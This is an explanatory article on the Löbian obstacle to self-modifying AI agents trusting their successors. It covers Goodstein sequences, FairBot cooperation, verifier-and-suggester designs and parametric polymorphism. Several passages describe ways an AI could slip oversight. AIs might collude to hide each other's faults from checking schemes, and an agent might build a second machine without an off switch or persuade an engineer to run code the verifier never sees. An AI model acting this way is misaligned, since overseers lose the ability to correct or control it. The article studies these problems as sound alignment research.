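An agent that uses PA+ω can approve a successor that uses PA+n for any whole number n, but it has to write a particular n into the successor's code. Each later successor must use a lower number, so the chain eventually runs out, whether the agent chooses a billion or a billion billion. Starting at ω+5 adds five generations before the chain reaches ω, where the agent has to choose a whole number. Higher ordinals only delay this choice, since any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

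### What the successor can no longer prove

The levels also differ in what they can prove about ordinary whole numbers, and Goodstein sequences are a good example. To make one, choose a starting number and write it using powers of 2, writing any large exponents the same way. Then replace every 2 with a 3, subtract 1, and write the result using powers of 3. Next, replace every 3 with a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins like this:

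| Number | Written out | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2^2 | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3^2 + 2·3 + 2 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4^2 + 2·4 + 1 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5^2 + 2·5 | ω^2·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 2·6^2 + 6 + 5 | ω^2·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers in the first column grow for a very long time but eventually fall to 0, after more than 10^100,000,000 steps. Raising the base doesn't change the ordinal in the last column, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Since ordinals can't decrease forever, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. The chains of agents are finite for the same reason.

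For each starting number, PA proves that the sequence reaches 0, but it doesn't prove the single sentence "for every starting number, the sequence reaches 0". The general argument uses all the ordinals that can appear in the last column. For any tower in the list ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, some of these ordinals are larger. The smallest ordinal above all the towers is called ε0. PA can rule out infinite descent below any one of the towers, but not below ε0.

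PA+1 can prove the general sentence. According to *A mathematical commitment without computational strength* (2020), Kreisel and Lévy showed that adding the axioms of PA+1 to PA is equivalent to adding induction up to ε0. *Goodstein revisited* (2014) proves in PA that a broad class of Goodstein sequences, including the ones described here, all reach 0 if and only if no sequence of ordinals below ε0 computed by a certain simple kind of program descends forever. Induction up to ε0 rules out such a descent, so PA+1 proves that all of these Goodstein sequences reach 0.

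This could affect what an agent may do. Suppose the only way to change the registers is to switch on a machine that puts 1 in each of them and then takes a number from a customer. The machine works through that number's Goodstein sequence and changes the registers to 2 and 6 when the sequence reaches 0. If the sequence never ended, the registers would stay at 1 and 1, which would cost $1000. If we ignore how long the sequence takes, an agent with PA+1 can prove that the machine is safe to use. Its successor with PA can prove this only if it learns the customer's number first. Otherwise, it has to leave the machine off and earn nothing.

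A successor should be able to do at least what its parent could, but each successor in this chain can prove less than its parent. An AI might go a long time without noticing the difference between PA+100 and PA+99, since few real tasks depend on Goodstein sequences.

### Three repairs that fail

In the shrinking chain, each theory proves the soundness schema for the one below it. One could try to reverse this with an endless list of theories, T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each has the soundness schema for the *next* one among its axioms. An agent that uses T0 could approve a successor that uses T1, which could approve one that uses T2. The theories all have the same form, so the successors don't seem to get weaker. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply either, because no theory has its own soundness schema as an axiom.

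Unfortunately, the theories are too similar. Suppose T0 proves that 15 = 12. The proof may use axioms of T0 such as "if T1 proves ψ, then ψ". If we add 1 to the number of every theory that the proof mentions, this axiom becomes "if T2 proves ψ, then ψ", which is an axiom of T1. The other steps remain valid, so the result is a proof in T1 that 15 = 12.

The same renumbering works for any sentence φ that doesn't itself mention the theories. It's so mechanical that T0 can prove that it always works. Writing □₀ for "T0 proves" and □₁ for "T1 proves", T0 then has the following:

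□₀φ → □₁φ, by renumbering

□₁φ → φ, by an axiom of T0

□₀φ → φ, from the first two

So T0 does prove its own soundness schema for these sentences after all. By Löb's theorem, it proves every one of them, including 15 = 12. An agent that used T0 could prove that it was safe to set the registers to 3 and 5. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper also contains a version of the list that avoids this, by attaching a condition to each axiom so that the renumbering no longer goes through.)

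Another idea is to change what the agents have to prove. Call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable, and let agents take any action that they can prove acceptable. Instead of proving that a is safe, A1 only has to get from "T proves that a is acceptable" to "a is acceptable", which follows from the definition. But this means that T proves "if T proves that a is acceptable, then a is acceptable" for every action a. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every action is acceptable, including 3 and 5. This is the case Henkin asked about, because an unsafe action is acceptable only if T proves that it is.

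The last idea relies on the designers' belief in T. They would accept an action if T proves it safe, if T proves that T proves it safe, or so on for any finite number of layers. So they could let A0 act when it proves that a is safe or that, for some number k, there is a k-layer proof that a is safe. A1 then knows that T proves such a k exists. But to conclude that k does exist, A1 has to infer that a statement is true because T proves it, which is the step it was already missing.

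### Programs that cooperate

Löb's theorem can also be useful when φ is something we want. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then one extra space in the code would prevent cooperation. FairBot, a more flexible program, looks for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one.

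When two FairBots play each other, each seems to be waiting for the other. Levine explains how Löb's theorem resolves this, a result due to a group that included Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Christiano and Fallenstein. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, then each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. PA can prove this from the programs' code, which means that PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem PA proves φ, so the FairBots do cooperate. A1 couldn't take the step from □φ to φ, because a proof that 3 and 5 were safe wouldn't make them safe. The step works here because a proof that the FairBots cooperate causes them to do so.

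FairBot may search forever if there is no proof to find. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") stops once it has tried all proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, two DupocBots also cooperate, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Levine says that how high it has to be is an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used the proof-checking program Lean 4 to verify results of this kind. They point out that cooperation between AIs isn't always good for people. Some safety methods have one AI check another's work, and the two could cooperate by covering up each other's faults. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation.

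## Which design assumptions create the obstacle, and what does dropping each one cost?

In the register task, A0 would act only on a correct proof, but A1 still couldn't approve it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff traced the trouble to three principles they wanted self-modifying agents to follow. Each seems reasonable, but the obstacle appears when a proof-based agent has to follow all three.

The Vingean principle is that a parent should be able to trust a smarter successor without predicting its particular actions. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who argued that people can't foresee what a mind much smarter than their own will do. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they could have beaten the world champion themselves. But they knew how it chose its moves, so they had good reason to expect strong ones. A1 likewise knew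 how A0 chose its actions but not which ones it would choose, so it needed to infer "a is safe" from "T proves that a is safe" for every action a that A0 might choose.

The tiling principle is that agents of a given design should approve successors of the same design. Fallenstein and Soares expected a self-improving AI to leave most of its architecture alone most of the time. An AI that is only adding a faster sorting routine shouldn't have to adopt different mathematics or different goals. The principle also matters for safety, because an AI that can't justify keeping its own design may have a motive to change it, and the change might remove safeguards.

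The naturalistic principle is that an agent should judge building or changing an agent by the same rule it uses for any other action. Many formal models of AI instead place the agent outside its world. One of them is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which assumes that its future versions will keep maximising expected utility. A real AI runs on hardware that it, or somebody else, can alter. Fallenstein and Soares point out that it might also spread over many computers, and then no single machine would be "the agent". In their model, each action includes what the agent does to the world and the program it leaves itself with, so leaving the program unchanged is a choice like any other.

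### Predicting the successor after all

Without the Vingean principle, A1 could simulate A0, see it choose 2 and 6, and read its proof. Löb's theorem restricts only the general claim about every proof, so A1 could go ahead on the basis of this particular one.

The drawback is that A1 has to do all of A0's thinking. If A0 is a thousand times faster, A1 needs almost three years to simulate one day of its work. A1 also has to simulate any successors that A0 builds, and how all of them would respond to anything they might observe. This is feasible only if A0 is not much cleverer than A1, and then there is less reason to build A0.

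A1 could let A0 search for proofs and check each one before A0 acts. This would save A1 most of the work, since checking a proof usually takes far less time than finding it. An auditor could also inspect the proof for every action. But A1 would have to stay involved, just as the pharmacist would have to come in every day to countersign her successor's prescriptions, and A0 could act no faster than A1 could check its proofs.

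### Successors of another kind

Dropping the tiling principle allows the shrinking chain, in which an agent with PA+3 approves one with PA+2. It also allows a successor that never looks for proofs. Suppose A1 builds one that tries pairs of numbers, adds and multiplies each pair, and sets the registers only when the results are 8 and 12. A1 can prove in PA that this successor is safe without knowing which pair it will find, because PA proves that the successor's method of adding and multiplying is correct. The successor will never choose 3 and 5, because it will calculate their product as 15. A0 was hard to approve because it would act on any proof in T, however roundabout.

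The calculating successor can do only jobs in which a direct calculation settles whether an action is safe. It couldn't decide whether to switch on the machine that runs customers' Goodstein sequences, because that requires a general theorem. It also has no way to approve a successor of its own. A1 would have to give it a way to do so, along with a new argument that this was safe.

People auditing the line of successors would face the same problem. If every generation works differently, studying one thoroughly reveals little about the next. With a tiling design, they could study the design once and rely on the result for the millionth generation.

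### One rule for oneself, another for the world

An agent that drops the naturalistic principle can have a separate rule for changes to its own program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered one such rule. The agent still has to prove that its actions in the outside world are safe, but for a rewrite it has to prove only that the new program will act on proofs of safety.

To write this out so that it covers later rewrites too, call a program P careful if it meets two conditions:

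- If P takes an outside action a, then □Safe(a).
- If P rewrites itself into a program Q, then □Careful(Q).

The split rule is then:

take an outside action a only if T ⊢ Safe(a)

rewrite into P only if T ⊢ Careful(P)

("Careful" appears in its own definition, which is allowed for the same reason that L could mention itself in the proof of Löb's theorem.)

Suppose A1 considers rewriting itself into A0, which follows the same rule. A1 can see from A0's code that a checker blocks every outside action that lacks a proof of safety and every rewrite that lacks a proof of carefulness. That is all Careful(A0) requires. A1 never has to infer Safe(a) from □Safe(a), so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

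The designers still want to know that the actions really are safe, and they can infer this themselves if they assume that everything T proves is true. Then A0 is careful, because T proved that it was. Every outside action A0 takes has a proof of safety, so it is safe. Any program A0 turns into is careful too, and the argument repeats for each generation. Only the designers need the assumption about T, and they make it once, at the beginning. This arrangement is attractive for an auditor, who has one theory and one checker to examine.

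*Working through a small tiling result* uses a similar idea. A program approves itself by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. According to the post, the idea comes from a suggestion made 13 years earlier, and the solution will probably be brittle.

One weakness of the split rule is that it lets the agent turn itself into a program that only rewrites itself into itself, forever. This program takes no outside actions, so it is careful if T proves that it is careful. The claim that it is careful is therefore Henkin's sentence again, and T proves it by Löb's theorem. Becoming this program leaves both registers at 0 forever, which costs nothing but never earns the $20.

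Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's objection was more serious. The agent can also build new agents outside itself, and these come under the looser rule for outside actions. That rule requires a proof that the result will be G or ∅, but it doesn't require the new agent to have a proof checker or any other safeguard that the designers wrote into the rule for rewrites. This would do no harm if G covered everything the designers cared about. But designers who fear they have left something out of G might, for example, use the rewrite rule to preserve an off switch. The agent could keep its own off switch and build a second machine without one.

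The boundary also means that the agent may overwrite itself with A0 but may not start the identical program on the computer next door, because it would first have to prove Safe(a) and would meet the obstacle again. Designers could extend the rewrite rule to every agent that the AI builds, but then they would have to define "agent". It isn't obvious whether the rule should cover a thermostat, or an email asking an engineer to write a program.

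The split rule also limits every later generation to T. A successor with a stronger theory might act on a proof that has no equivalent in T, so A1 couldn't show that the successor was careful. The agent can therefore approve improvements to its speed or search methods, but not to its mathematics.

Another drawback is that the agent follows the rewrite rule without being able to show that doing so is safe. In a similar case, a commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* compared an agent built to treat "information is good" as a brute fact with one that seeks information because it expects to make better decisions with it. The commenter thought the second agent was more robust. It could keep a rule of thumb because the rule seemed to work, and presumably drop it if it stopped working.

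### A checker that the AI may not rewrite

A more practical design keeps the checker in place, like a pharmacist who countersigns prescriptions. Fallenstein and Soares divide their agent into an untrusted suggester and a verifier that checks the suggester's proofs. Unless a suggestion comes with a valid proof that it is at least as good as the fallback, the agent takes the fallback, which could be to do nothing.

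They connect this to AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of building an AI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The verifier and the fallback are meant to prevent destruction, and the suggester is meant to do some good. The suggester could be anything, even a neural network that nobody understands, because a bad suggestion has no effect without a valid proof.

Fallenstein and Soares let their agent replace its verifier, and it runs into the obstacle when it tries to do so. Designers could prevent such replacements by storing the verifier in memory that the AI can't write to. The AI could still replace its suggester as often as it liked.

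This helps less than it seems to, because an agent may need to trust its own later decisions even if it never rewrites anything. Suppose it can change only one register a day. Today it could put 2 in the first register. Tomorrow it will either find a next step that provably leads to G or ∅, or set the first register back to 0. Today's step is harmless if tomorrow's proof is right. But the agent can't prove in T that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true, so it can't take today's step unless it also works out tomorrow's. Designers could exempt the agent's own later decisions from the proof, much as AIXI takes them for granted, but that would be another special rule for the agent.

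The choice of fallback matters too. If the fallback is to carry on as a suggester and verifier, the design is essentially Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has to prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on. As Fallenstein and Soares explain, the machine can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. An inconsistent verifier might accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best one, so the machine can't prove that any rewrite beats carrying on. Doing nothing is an easier fallback to beat, because the agent can work out its outcome without knowing whether its verifier is sound.

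A different problem arises when the agent has to rely on evidence. According to *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the split between verifier and suggester won't work for agents that maximise expected utility, because probabilistic reasoning is not monotonic. New evidence can overturn a probable conclusion, though it can't invalidate a proof. For example, a suggester could offer ten true reports suggesting that a bridge is sound and leave out an eleventh about a crack. The verifier could confirm all ten, but it would have to repeat the suggester's search to find out whether anything was missing.

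Fallenstein and Soares avoid this by giving the verifier a mathematical definition of expected utility and accepting only proofs that use this definition. The definition has to contain essentially everything the AI knows about its surroundings. An auditor could check the verifier's code and theory, and could at least read the definition. But the AI couldn't adopt a better verifier or a stronger theory, or correct the definition if it turned out to describe the world incorrectly.

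### A proof with every modification

In his exchange with Fallenstein, Steinhardt proposed to check the changes themselves. In his example, the AI replaces a routine called chooseAction with a new one, chooseAction2, only after proving that

there is an N such that for all n > N, utility2(n) > utility(n)

Here utility(n) is the utility at step n with the old routine, and utility2(n) is the utility with the new one. Besides sorting states into groups, Steinhardt suggested a more general scheme in which every proposed modification comes with a proof that it is safe. The AI would have to reject safe changes that have no proof, but he didn't think this would limit the AI much.

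Fallenstein replied that this was where MIRI had started. She agreed that no method can decide Steinhardt's condition for every program, and gave as an example a routine that first uses the method to check whether it meets the condition itself. If the answer is yes, it acts exactly like the old routine and so does no better, and if the answer is no, it acts like some routine that does meet the condition, so the answer is wrong either way. But she said this was unrelated to the Löbian obstacle. She was concerned with one kind of replacement, a program that also accepts modifications only with a proof, because a careful AI would most want to build that kind.

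Fallenstein also asked why anyone should think Steinhardt's first AI was safe. The argument for its safety is that it accepts a change only with a proof that the change is safe, and that any change proved safe is safe. Steinhardt had called this argument naive when the AI used it about its successor, and said the proofs would have to involve some actual work. She thought the AI needed the argument as much as its designers did. Steinhardt wasn't convinced that he would use it about the first AI either.

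Fallenstein's reply is good if the new routine may change the rule for accepting modifications, but weaker if that rule stays fixed and the AI replaces only chooseAction, with routines simple enough to analyse. An auditor could then read a specific proof for each change. However, this restriction would rule out routines that use open-ended reasoning, which are probably the most useful.

Another commenter in the exchange imagined an AI controlling a robot arm in a box that contains cake ingredients and a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may also edit a copy of its whole program, including the safety module, and switch to the copy if the module approves. The commenter asked whether the module would veto replacing bubble sort with merge sort, a faster way to sort a list.

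The AI can prove that both sorting methods return the same list every time, so the new program does exactly what the old one would have done, apart from its timing. This shows that the change adds no danger, but not that the old program was safe. A change that improves the cakes is different, because the arm must do something the old program wouldn't have done. The old module can check each new movement if it is still in place, but if the AI has replaced it too, the AI needs grounds for trusting the new module.

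### A learning system with a fixed top level

Designers could also keep the learning procedure fixed and let everything it produces change. A commenter suggested this to Abram Demski, a tiling-agents researcher who had by then given up the proof-based approach for a probabilistic one. The commenter proposed assuming a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, general enough for the resulting AI to become very powerful, and hoped this would make it easier to prove or argue that the AI had desirable properties. On this view, present-day deep learning already works this way, since engineers write a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, and changes to those numbers don't normally alter the procedure.

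An earlier commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* had described an AI that could change its database of beliefs but not its algorithms for thinking and deciding. Even if this AI came to believe that it should overwrite all its beliefs with the digits of π, it would be unable to do so. But the commenter saw a difficulty with the AI's main goal, which is fixed as part of the decision algorithm but makes sense only in light of beliefs that can change. For example, the wording of a goal to keep patients healthy could stay the same while the AI's idea of health changed.

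How much a fixed part restricts a system depends on what the rest can do. Others in the same discussion brought up the universal Turing machine, a theoretical computer with a fixed table of rules. It can run any program on its tape, including one that rewrites itself. An auditor who confirmed that the table never changes would learn almost nothing about how the machine will behave.

Demski also worried that if nobody knows what algorithm training has produced in the learning system, nobody can rule out that it contains inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. He added that it isn't enough to know what the system would learn in the long run, because an interesting learner takes too long to get there. The commenter replied that good enough arguments about the whole system would also show that any inner agents were too limited to start improving themselves. But the commenter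 didn't have these arguments, and doubted that people could work out how to train such a system within two decades.

This proposal restricts improvement the least, since it rules out only changes to the learning procedure. It also gives an auditor the least information, because people can read the training code and test the result but can't yet read most of what the system has learned.

### A core that only people may change

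People can give up on unlimited self-improvement and reserve for themselves the power to change a small core, such as the verifier and its theory T. Löb's theorem doesn't stop them from improving that core. They may have grounds for trusting T that T itself can't supply, and they can replace it with a stronger theory once they have checked that theory.

If Christiano is right that an AI needs tens of major changes at most, the number of reviews is manageable. Intel's verification of its chip took twenty person-years. Fifty reviews of that size would take 1,000 person-years, or 200 people working for five years. A large company could afford that, but an AI that must wait for reviewers may fall behind one that doesn't.

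A fixed core would provide most of what auditable self-modification requires for a property that people can state exactly. Suppose the AI must never spend more than $100 without a person's signature. People can read the core's code, confirm that every payment has to go through it, and let the rest of the program change. A pharmacist gets the same kind of assurance from a drug cabinet that needs two keys, whoever is working behind the counter.

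The AI's goals are much harder to protect in this way, because the core can enforce only what people have managed to write into it. It also controls only what passes through it. If the AI talks an engineer into running a new program on another company's computers, the verifier never checks that program. And if the core is a training procedure, nearly everything that determines the AI's behaviour lies outside it, in the learned parameters. An auditor could approve every change to the core and still not know whether last month's training had changed the AI's goals.

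## Can a proof-based agent trust successors that reason as strongly as it does?

An agent can keep all three principles if it accepts a slightly weaker kind of trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper describes two constructions in which an agent approves a successor with equally strong mathematics, and that successor can approve another, without end. Marcello Herreshoff devised one, infinite descent, and Benja Fallenstein devised the other, parametric polymorphism.

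### Four requirements

An endless line of successors was only one of four things that the paper asked for:

- The agent can tile indefinitely, without its successors' mathematics getting weaker.
- Its general beliefs are coherent. If it can show that it would accept φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on through all the numbers, it also accepts "φ(n) for every n".
- It can rely on what it learns by inspecting itself. If it works out from its own code that it could prove φ, it can use φ without first writing out the proof.
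- It gives an outside prover the same trust. If another machine with the same axioms has proved φ, the agent can use φ.

Self-inspection matters because, as Weaver points out, a proof may be astronomically long even when a short argument shows that it exists.

Weaver also shows that no consistent theory T of the kind Löb's theorem covers can fully meet the requirement about general beliefs, so an agent can at best come close. Let φ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T". For any n, either a calculation confirms φ(n), so T proves it, or n does encode such a proof, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). T can carry out this argument itself, so it proves that, for every n, it can prove φ(n). If T could then conclude that φ(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

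### Herreshoff's infinite descent

An endless list of theories, each with the soundness schema for the next among its axioms, turned out to be inconsistent. Herreshoff rescued the list by adding a condition. Let ψ(n) be "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC". The theory Tₙ consists of PA together with an axiom of this form for each property φ:

if ψ(n), then for every x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x)

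For any particular n, an agent can find out whether ψ(n) is true by decoding n and checking the result. If ZFC is consistent, ψ(n) is always true. So T0 proves the soundness schema for T1, T1 proves it for T2, and so on. In the register task, an A1 that uses T0 can complete its argument for an A0 that uses T1. The successor's theory differs from its parent's only in its subscript.

The renumbering that ruined the earlier list no longer works. A proof in T0 may use ψ(0), and the renumbered proof would need ψ(1), which has to be checked by a separate calculation. To show that renumbering always succeeds, T0 would have to prove that ψ(n) is true for every n, and hence that ZFC is consistent.

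This only removes one route to a contradiction. The argument that T0 has no contradiction at all, as long as ZFC has none, is short and rather surprising:

1. Reasoning in ZFC, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent. Then some number encodes a contradiction, say 1,000. Since ψ(1,000) is false, the extra axioms of T1000 hold trivially. Its other axioms are those of PA, so everything T1000 proves is true. That makes the axioms of T999 true, and so on down to T0. So T0 is consistent.
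2. ZFC therefore proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T0 is consistent". Turned around, this is "if T0 is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent".
3. Now suppose that T0 really is inconsistent. ZFC can confirm this by checking the contradictory proof, so by step 2 it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC is then inconsistent.

Every theory in the list proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which is a serious flaw in the construction. Let C be the sentence "ZFC is consistent", which makes all the conditions true at once. Tₙ with C added proves that Tₙ₊₁ with C added is consistent, because if Tₙ₊₁ refuted C, then C would be false. Let W be the sentence "for some n, Tₙ with C added is consistent". PA with W added proves that, for some n, Tₙ with C added is consistent and also proves W. Since that theory includes PA, its consistency implies that PA with W added is consistent. PA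 with W added therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means W is false, and every Tₙ refutes C.

An agent that uses T0 can rule out any particular number as the code of a contradiction in ZFC, yet it is certain that some number encodes one. Suppose the agent can change the registers only by switching on a machine that puts 1 in each of them, searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and changes them to 2 and 6 when it finds one. The agent can prove that the search will succeed, so it judges the machine safe. If ZFC is consistent, the search never ends and the agent loses $1000.

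### Putting a task off forever

Choosing a condition other than ψ wouldn't have helped. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2013) reports a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if every theory in an infinite list includes PA and proves that the next theory is sound, then all the theories in the list have only nonstandard models.

A model of a theory is a collection of objects that makes its axioms true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the standard model of PA, but PA also has nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A theory with only nonstandard models has at least one axiom that is false of the ordinary numbers. Herreshoff's T0 is an example, since the number that supposedly encodes a contradiction in ZFC can't be an ordinary number.

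The theorem gets its name from an agent with a job to do. Suppose the agent must press a button, and any day will do. On day n it uses Tₙ, and it follows this rule:

press the button today unless Tₙ₊₁ proves that the agent will press it on a later day

Tₙ can prove that the agent will press the button on day n or later. Either the agent presses it on day n, or Tₙ₊₁ proves that the agent will press it on a later day. In the second case the agent will press it later, because Tₙ₊₁ is sound.

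The same argument works in Tₙ₊₁, which proves that the agent will press the button on day n + 1 or later. That proof is enough for the agent to do nothing on day n. Since this holds for every n, the agent never presses the button, although T₀ proves that it will.

In Fallenstein's story, nobody had ever proved the theorem because the chain of mathematicians had no beginning. Here the chain of agent versions has no end, and although each version is right that the next one reasons as well as it does, none of them ever presses the button.

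According to MIRI's announcement of the 2014 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, naive designs either let the agent put off an important task forever or prevent it from justifying even obviously safe rewrites. A solution to the Löbian obstacle should therefore allow some of the trust that Löb's theorem rules out, but not unlimited trust in the agent's later self, which would be mistaken.

One sensible limit depends on the kind of goal. If an agent's goal is never to lose $1000, a single bad day shows that it has failed. If its goal is to press a button eventually, no number of days without a press shows that it has failed, because there is always tomorrow. In a later version of Herreshoff's construction, which MIRI's researchers called the consistency waterfall, the extra axiom of Tₙ is much weaker:

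if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

This is enough for the first kind of goal, at least in a world whose events the theory can calculate. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that no day would go wrong, and then day 50 went wrong. Tₙ₊₁ could also prove by calculation that day 50 goes wrong, so it would be inconsistent. But the axiom doesn't justify waiting to press the button, because a consistent theory can prove that someone will press it even if nobody ever does. The new theories also have no false axioms if ZFC is consistent, so they don't share the original flaw.

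### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein replaced the list of theories with a single theory, Tκ, for every generation to use. The Greek letter κ (kappa) stands for a whole number that the theory doesn't specify. Programmers use the term "parametric polymorphism" for code that works in the same way whatever type of data it receives, and here a proof has to work whatever number κ is. Besides the axioms of PA, Tκ has an axiom of this form for each property φ:

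for every x, if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1)

This is the soundness schema, except that if Tκ proves a statement about κ, the agent may conclude that statement only about κ − 1.

We can show by induction that everything Tκ proves is true, whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms hold trivially because they apply only when κ > 0, and the other axioms are those of PA. Suppose that everything Tκ proves is true when κ is 5. If κ is 6, the new axioms mean only that whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of 5, which is what we just supposed. So all the axioms are true when κ is 6, and so is everything that follows from them. The same argument takes us from any number to the next.

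Löb's theorem doesn't cause trouble, because when Tκ can't already prove φ, it proves "if Tκ proves φ, then φ" only on the condition that κ > 0. It can't prove that κ > 0, since everything it proves has to be true when κ is 0.

To use the new axiom, an agent needs a goal that mentions κ. Suppose the register task goes on for many days, and a day is safe if it ends with the registers either at a solution or both at 0. Let Safe(a, κ) mean "if the agent takes action a today, then today and the days after it are safe, up to κ days in all". Every agent follows this rule:

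take an action a only after proving Safe(a, κ) in Tκ

If it finds no such proof, it leaves the registers alone and builds nothing. Now suppose A1 wants to leave both registers at 0 today and hand over to A0, which follows the same rule. A1 can argue in Tκ:

1. If κ is 0, there are no days to worry about. So suppose that κ > 0.
2. Today is safe, because the registers stay at 0.
3. Tomorrow, A0 will take an action b only if Tκ proves Safe(b, κ), counting from tomorrow.
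4. By the new axiom, Safe(b, κ − 1). So the κ − 1 days starting tomorrow are safe.
5. If A0 takes no action, those days are safe too.
6. Today and the κ − 1 days after it make κ safe days.

Line 4 is the step that A1 couldn't take in the original task. A0's proof covers one day less for A1 than for A0, but A1 also needs one day less because it has dealt with today itself. A0 can use the same argument, with the same theory, about its own successor, and so can every agent after it.

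### Three generations with κ = 3

Suppose κ is 3, and that Monday's agent hands over to Tuesday's, which hands over to Wednesday's.

| Agent | Value of κ in the argument | Day the agent secures itself | Days that depend on its successor's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's | 3 | Monday | Tuesday and Wednesday |
| Tuesday's | 2 | Tuesday | Wednesday |
| Wednesday's | 1 | Wednesday | none |

Monday's agent must ensure three safe days. It keeps Monday safe by leaving the registers alone. Tuesday's agent will act only on a proof that κ days starting on Tuesday are safe, and the axiom lets Monday's agent use this proof with κ = 2. For those two days, Tuesday's agent keeps Tuesday safe and uses the proof Wednesday's agent acts on, with κ = 1. Wednesday's agent keeps Wednesday safe. It may hand over to a fourth agent, but κ − 1 is then 0, so the argument covers none of that agent's days.

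Although the numbers 3, 2, 1 resemble the finite chain from PA+3 down to PA, no agent here has a particular number in its code, as each agent in that chain did. Tuesday's agent has a proof that works for every κ, and 2 is only the value that Monday's agent needs. If we start counting from Tuesday with κ equal to 3, the same proof covers Thursday as well. The designers know that Tκ is sound for every value of κ, so they can start from a million or any other number. Every day is only finitely many days away, so some value of κ is large enough to reach it, and the designers can conclude that no day will ever go wrong.

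None of the agents can draw this conclusion. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the resulting state of belief odd. Each agent behaves as if it cared about the next κ days and nothing after them. It can prove that if κ > 0, its theory is consistent. If κ is 0, it has no grounds to think that its theory or its successor's is consistent, but it still hands over because there are no days left to protect. Its successor then sets out to protect κ days of its own, one of which the parent had no reason to care about.

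It would also be unsafe to tell the agent the value of κ, because the agents' good behavior depends on not knowing how many days they must prove safe. With an extra axiom that κ is 3, Monday's agent would only have to prove that three days were safe, and it could approve a successor that was certain to lose $1000 on Thursday.

The unknown κ also prevents procrastination. If the agent's goal is to press the button within κ days, it has to press it today, because κ might be 1. This is a little too strict, because the agent couldn't wait until Friday even if Friday were a much better day. The designers can fix this by setting a deadline. If every day from day 10 on counts as unsafe unless someone has pressed the button, the agent can wait until day 10 and can hand over to successors that wait until then.

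Fallenstein later worked on a more powerful version with ordinals, in which an agent can have the goal of doing something eventually and take some time before choosing a deadline. An ordinal such as ω allows this because stepping down from ω means choosing a whole number. Another variant separated κ from the number of days so that an agent could prove useful bounds on its expected utility over a future of any length, but this brought procrastination back. An attempt to extend this variant to ordinals failed because one step of the proof subtracted 1 from κ, and there is no ordinal just before ω.

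### How the two constructions compare

| Requirement | Infinite descent | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles indefinitely | Yes | Yes, for goals that cover the next κ steps |
| Has coherent general beliefs | No | Partly, with one step lost |
| Can rely on self-inspection | No | Yes for facts that don't mention κ; otherwise with one step lost |
| Trusts an outside prover equally | No, only provers with a higher-numbered theory | Yes for facts that don't mention κ; otherwise with one step lost |

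Herreshoff's agents can't trust agents that use the same theory as they do. An agent that uses T0 can accept whatever its own successor, or the successor of a neighbour that also uses T0, proves in T1. It can't accept what the neighbour itself proves in T0, or rely on its own future proofs in T0.

Fallenstein's agents do better than the machine described earlier, which couldn't act on its assistant's report of a proof. If a machine and its assistant both use Tκ and the assistant reports a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the machine can infer "if κ > 0, then Goldbach's conjecture is true". This is as useful as the conjecture itself for deciding what to do, because if κ is 0, there are no days to protect. But if the assistant reports a proof of Safe(a, κ), the machine can infer only Safe(a, κ − 1). That is one day less than its rule requires, so it must secure the extra day itself or check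 the assistant's proof.

General beliefs fall short in the same way. If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(n, κ) for each number n, the agent can infer that φ(n, κ − 1) is true for every n. This nearly meets the requirement, but by Weaver's argument, no consistent theory of this kind could meet it exactly.

### Checking the argument by machine

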